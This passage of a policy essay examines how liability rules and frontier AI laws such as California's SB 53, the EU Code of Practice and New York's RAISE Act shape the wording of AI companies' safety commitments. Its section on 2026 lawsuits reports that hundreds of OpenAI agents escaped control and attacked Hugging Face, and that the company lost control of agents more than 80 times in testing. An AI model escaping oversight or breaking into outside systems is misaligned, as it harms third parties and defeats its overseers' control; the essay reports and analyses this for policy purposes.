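| Urgenda order | National emissions compared with 1990 | Public statistics and the courts | A return to court | Target narrowly met |

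Measuring every company the same way did the most to make their conduct checkable. The Toxics Release Inventory had a common measure, so outsiders could use its data to test Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, which had none. The measure doesn't have to be a physical quantity, since the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) based its grades partly on inspectors' judgment, but the same people have to apply it to every company.

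Outside verification helped only when the verifier had a definite standard to compare a company with. Penalties probably mattered too, though the threat of expulsion is weak if members lose little by leaving. King similarly concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs draw on pressure from government or outside groups and evaluate members clearly and impartially.

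Selection effects weaken the case for copying INPO more than the case against Responsible Care. Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care and try to correct for which ones joined. With INPO, the measure, the inspectors, the insurer and the regulator were all present at once in an industry that feared being shut down, so nobody can tell which of them was essential, or whether INPO would have worked in an industry with less to fear.

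Selection also affects which programs get studied. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because federal law had already made chemical plants count their releases, and they say a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. A government that wants to know whether AI companies' promises work would therefore do well to require common measurements before the promises have had time to succeed or fail. Even simple figures would help, such as the number of serious security incidents or the hours a company paused training, if every company had to count them the same way.

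## How liability and the new AI laws affect the wording of commitments

AI companies' safety promises can have legal consequences even where no AI law applies. In the United States, general advertising and securities law can make a company liable for a specific false statement, but not for most vague ones. California, the European Union and New York now have laws written for frontier AI. Those laws are more likely to produce clear commitments if regulators can reject vague ones as well as punish companies for breaking precise ones.

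### Puffery and deception

Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, and US courts generally don't hold companies liable for it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was not, on its own, a factual claim that a rival could challenge.

Courts have treated many statements about ethics and compliance the same way. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had described its policies for obeying the law and then received government sanctions for failures in its Medicare business. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the statements were too generic for investors to rely on. An AI company that says it "takes safety seriously" could make the same argument.

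Specific claims carry more legal risk than vague ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of falsely advertising "end-to-end" encryption while keeping keys that could have unlocked customers' meetings, and Zoom settled. If Zoom had advertised only "strong security", the FTC would have had a much harder case.

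A broad statement can still expose a company to liability if the company knows facts that contradict it. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing said the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The Securities and Exchange Commission found that when Boeing said this, it knew of a continuing safety problem with the flight-control feature involved. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

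Vague wording also doesn't protect a company whose conduct would be unlawful regardless of what it promised. The hotel group Wyndham told customers that it made "commercially reasonable" efforts to protect their data, and hackers then broke into its systems three times. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the company for unfair security practices. This fits the earlier point that discretionary wording blocks a charge of breaking a promise but not a charge of negligence.

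The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but state attorneys general often can. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can grow quickly when a company repeats a claim to many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 violations.

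In the earlier model of wording, these rules increase what a company loses if it is proven to have missed a commitment, but they don't penalize vague wording, which gives companies another reason to be vague.

### Warnings to investors

Securities law gives companies a reason to be specific about their risks. A 1995 federal law protects a listed company when a forecast turns out to be wrong, if the company accompanied the forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could change the result. The law doesn't protect forecasts in an initial public offering, but a similar court-made doctrine can. Investors in an offering can also sue the company over an important false statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it had strong legal reasons to describe its risks fully in its prospectus, the document that offers shares to investors.

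A warning can mislead if the danger has already happened. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue over that wording. By the same reasoning, an AI company whose models have broken into outside systems would risk a similar lawsuit if it told investors only that its models "could" do so.

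These rules apply to warnings, which are different from commitments. A warning that "our safeguards may fail" doesn't oblige a company to have any particular safeguard. A company can therefore lower its legal risk both by being exact about dangers in its prospectus and by being vague about its duties in its safety framework.

The statements below are invented, and a court could decide differently on particular facts.

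| Statement | Likely treatment after something goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Puffery, unless the company knew facts that contradicted it |
| "Our staff monitor every test around the clock" | Deceptive if untrue |
| "We may pause a model where appropriate" | Very hard to prove false |
| "Our models could escape our control" | Helps against investors, unless a model had already escaped |

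### Whether legal rules make wording clearer

Privacy policies provide the best evidence on how legal rules change wording. Like safety frameworks, they are texts that companies write about their own conduct, and there are thousands to compare.

Reidenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, developed a vagueness score for privacy policies by counting conditions such as "as needed", generalizations such as "typically", verbs such as "may", and unspecified quantities such as "certain". Much of the discretionary wording in safety frameworks would fit these categories. They found that bank privacy notices based on a federal model form were less ambiguous than policies that companies in other industries wrote without one. Banks differ from those companies in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the form.

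The form may work because it lists reasons for sharing customers' data and has the bank answer yes or no to each. A bank that uses the form correctly also knows that its notice meets the legal requirements, so it has less reason to fear exact wording. A regulator could give AI companies a similar form, with blanks for the test, the score that triggers a review, the person who decides and the number of days allowed. AI companies could find this form harder to fill in, because they may not know which score indicates danger, whereas a bank knows whether it shares data with advertisers.

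The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, relied more on broad duties and large fines. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden et al., 2020) compared 6,278 policies from before and after the law took effect. The policies became considerably longer, covered more practices and were more specific on average, but many became less specific as they covered more. An AI law that lists subjects for companies to discuss might likewise produce longer frameworks without making each commitment more exact.

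There is also some evidence that the threat of lawsuits improves warnings. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) studied US companies before and after regulators made risk disclosures mandatory in annual reports. While disclosure was voluntary, companies that were more likely to face lawsuits disclosed more risks and updated the wording more often. The others caught up after the mandate. This pattern fits the incentives in securities law, but it doesn't suggest that lawsuits would lead companies to make more precise promises.

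### The 2026 lawsuits and the federal inquiry

No court appears to have yet ruled on whether a frontier AI company's safety wording was deceptive. The cases below involve allegations, and one of them hardly depends on wording.

| Proceeding | Main legal basis | How the company's words matter |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit against OpenAI, 29 September | Computer crime law | Very little |
| Eight states against OpenAI, 14 October | Consumer protection | States say it misled people about ChatGPT's safety |
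| FTC inquiry, subpoenas confirmed in October | Unfair or deceptive practices | Public statements can be compared with internal documents |
| Nonprofits against five companies, 12 November | Unfair business practices | Leaders' own warnings serve as evidence |
| California against OpenAI, 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | State says assurances about testing were misleading |

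Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia have sued OpenAI (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They accuse the company of breaking state consumer protection laws (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general says OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe even though the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt themselves and others. OpenAI replies that no system can be perfect and that its protections are "industry-leading".

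"Industry-leading" is typical puffery, but "safe" is harder to classify. It sounds just as general, yet a parent might reasonably rely on it, and internal evidence of harm could make it misleading, as with Boeing. These suits mainly concern a consumer product, not the severe risks that safety frameworks cover, but a ruling on what "safe" means would matter for both the product and the frameworks. The potential cost is also large, since a similar legal strategy won $942 million from Meta.

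California's suit bears more directly on safety frameworks. It concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The office also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

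"Constant oversight" is specific enough for a court to compare with OpenAI's records. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so OpenAI could lose on it even if the court treated the company's assurances as puffery. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This resembles the defense a competitor clause provides, because both use rivals' conduct as the standard of proper care.

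The complaint also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. If that argument succeeds, lawyers may advise AI companies to make their private rules vaguer as well. That would be bad for safety, because engineers need exact instructions. Researchers who compare a company's private rules with its public ones would also find it harder to detect blame avoidance.

The earlier nonprofit suit relies mostly on what OpenAI's agents did. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology argues that OpenAI broke a state computer crime law and cites another law, in force since January 2026, that bars companies from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The court may also have to consider whether the nonprofit can sue over an attack on someone else's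 computers.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If such warnings help plaintiffs win, executives will have a reason to say less in public, and Anthropic's Risk Reports could become less candid. Securities law will still give executives a reason to tell investors about serious risks.

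The FTC's inquiry has not led to charges. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports in early October that the agency was likely to escalate it. CBS News later reported that the FTC had confirmed it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The inquiry may matter even without a penalty, because it can give the agency internal records to compare with the companies' public claims.

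### Whether regulators can reject a vague text

California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" a list of subjects, including its thresholds and safeguards. Omitting thresholds would break the law, but describing a vague approach to them might not, because the law doesn't say how exact a threshold has to be.

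Lawyers seem to expect enforcement to focus on missing documents. The law firm Steptoe lists failing to publish a framework, make required disclosures or report incidents as examples of violations. But Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treat the required level of detail as something California must still decide as it implements the law. They defend the general approach of letting companies design their own practices, because companies have much of the expertise and lawmakers need more evidence before writing stricter rules.

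Two disputes show how much the wording of commitments matters under SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI answered the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its own framework's wording ambiguous. When the group accused it of at least three violations in September, OpenAI could less easily claim ambiguity, because its new Frontier Governance Framework promised to assess each new model in four risk categories and assign risk tiers. Forlini reports that the company published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

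OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53. It may have assigned tiers privately, and the dispute would then be about whether it had promised to publish them. Still, anyone could see that the three documents didn't include the tiers. If a court found one violation for each model, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. That is very little for OpenAI, but it could still make its lawyers more wary of exact promises.

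California has not announced any penalties under SB 53 so far. In February Nolan reported that the attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The first page of California's November complaint lists unfair competition and nuisance as the legal bases, not SB 53. Unfair competition law may also cost developers more than SB 53, because its small penalties add up with each violation.

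Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it, after the technology industry lobbied against it (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Companies could also give the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they use internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

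Under another amendment, developers have to report some kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), although it was one of the most serious known cases of developers losing control of their models. Exact legal wording can therefore make it clear which incidents count and still leave out serious ones.

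SB 53 makes quiet revisions harder. A company that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the law doesn't require the justification to be good. xAI would have had to explain a change from "would" to "may" if the law had been in force and the earlier text had been final.

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, at least for the four kinds of risk that the Code treats as most important. A promise only to avoid "unacceptable" risk wouldn't meet that requirement. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. In the White House accord, companies promised only to resolve issues promptly.

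The Code still leaves companies a lot of discretion, because they choose the tiers and the safeguards for each. They only have to publish summaries of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks, so the AI Office may be able to check a commitment that the public can't. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

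The European Commission gained the power to fine these companies on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It appears not to have fined any of these companies yet, so nobody knows how strictly it will interpret "measurable".

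New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let the state challenge a dangerous release even if the company had followed its own vague policy. The governor's amendments removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, which might ask for more detail than California does.

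| Law | Punishes breach of a company's own text? | Can a regulator reject a vague text? | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Clearly only if a required subject is missing | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, as evidence of breaking the Act | Yes, if its risk tiers aren't measurable | 3% of revenue or €15 million | Fines from August 2026 |
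| RAISE Act | Yes | Probably much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

Illinois has passed a similar law. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against putting a benchmark score in a statute, but a weaker one against requiring each company to choose a measurable score and update it when the test goes out of date, which is roughly what the EU does.

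### Wording changes near legal deadlines

The new laws most clearly affect what frameworks cover. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its older framework but covered harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, published three months before the EU could begin issuing fines. The four categories in that document are the ones the Code of Practice singles out, and its harm threshold closely follows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. These matches are hard to explain without the laws.

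The new document was less exact about consequences. It omitted the instruction to halt, which stayed in OpenAI's older, voluntary framework, and it set no graded tiers for manipulation, although the Code appears to require them for that risk. The AI Office's decision on whether to accept this will be an early test of how much vagueness the Code allows.

The February dispute over the older framework may also have affected OpenAI's decision to write a separate document for its legal duties. The EU deadline explains that decision equally well, and Anthropic had separated its documents before any such dispute. By separating their documents, both companies avoided attaching legal penalties to their most ambitious promises.

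Some companies loosened commitments just before they could become legally binding. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began. Google DeepMind removed its example of a twofold acceleration in September 2025, the month California's governor signed SB 53. These dates fit the view that legal exposure encourages vagueness, but they don't prove it. xAI may have had another reason, since Grok 4 had just exceeded the company's draft thresholds, and Google DeepMind had probably begun its revision well before the governor signed.

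In one counterexample, Google DeepMind tightened its conditions for accepting a risk in April 2026, wording them as requirements even though SB 53 was already in force and the state might be able to enforce them. Overall, the commitments have changed much as privacy policies did under the GDPR, covering more but gaining precision unevenly.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

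In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would do much more than enforce what companies have written themselves. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

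Experience in other industries suggests that risk assessments would be the least effective measure on their own. German banks' models understated the risk of their loans, and Boeing rated a deadly failure as less severe than it was. Outside testing should help if the tester has a definite standard to apply. There was no such standard when the chemical industry added certification to Responsible Care.

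However precisely a company words a commitment to stop a training run, outsiders can't see whether the run has stopped. Evaluators inside the company could, if they had access to the computing logs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already stations inspectors permanently at US nuclear plants, but their presence doesn't guarantee that problems are recognized or acted on. In 2001, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant hadn't recognized that the reactor vessel was corroding, and senior NRC officials held off on ordering a shutdown when the agency's technical staff pushed for one over suspected cracks in the control rod nozzles. Evaluators inside an AI company would also need a way to publish their findings or refer them to someone with the power to act.

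The power to block training is the closest of Amodei's proposals to licensing, but its effect depends on whether the company has to prove that training is safe or officials have to prove that it is dangerous. An aircraft maker can't sell a plane until it has shown that the design is safe. If an AI company could train any model unless officials proved the training dangerous, they would have to make that case about a system the company knew much better. Requiring approval in advance would put more pressure on the company to write exact safety claims, since a vague claim could delay its project.

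Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to compete. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.25% of revenue from a company that brings in $20 billion, but 10% from one that brings in $500 million. Exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 does from its strictest duties, could reduce this problem, but a company would still face the cost once it outgrew the exemption.

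Some suspicion is reasonable. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, asked California to strengthen it. An expert told Fortune that stronger rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. People also move between companies, research groups and government. By the time Ziosi and colleagues published their report on SB 53, one contributor had joined Anthropic, an adviser had joined OpenAI, and another contributor had joined the California agency that receives incident reports. This doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, but a regulator that needs expert evaluators will have trouble finding people without ties to the industry.

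The capture objection is weaker against the waiting period. The delay would hurt the company with the strongest model most and give its rivals time to catch up. A company trying to protect its lead would have little reason to propose that, unless it expected another company to be ahead. The objection also isn't a reason to prefer the existing arrangements, because companies already write most of their own rules under SB 53 and the White House accord.

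A fixed wait could still protect companies from their regulator. The nuclear industry once proposed a spending limit that would have ruled out many safety upgrades, and a 90-day wait could similarly give companies a right to continue on day 91. "Much stronger" would also need a definition, or each company would decide when the wait applied. Congress could deal with both problems by having the government define the term and by ending the wait only when an outside evaluator confirms that the required safeguards work.
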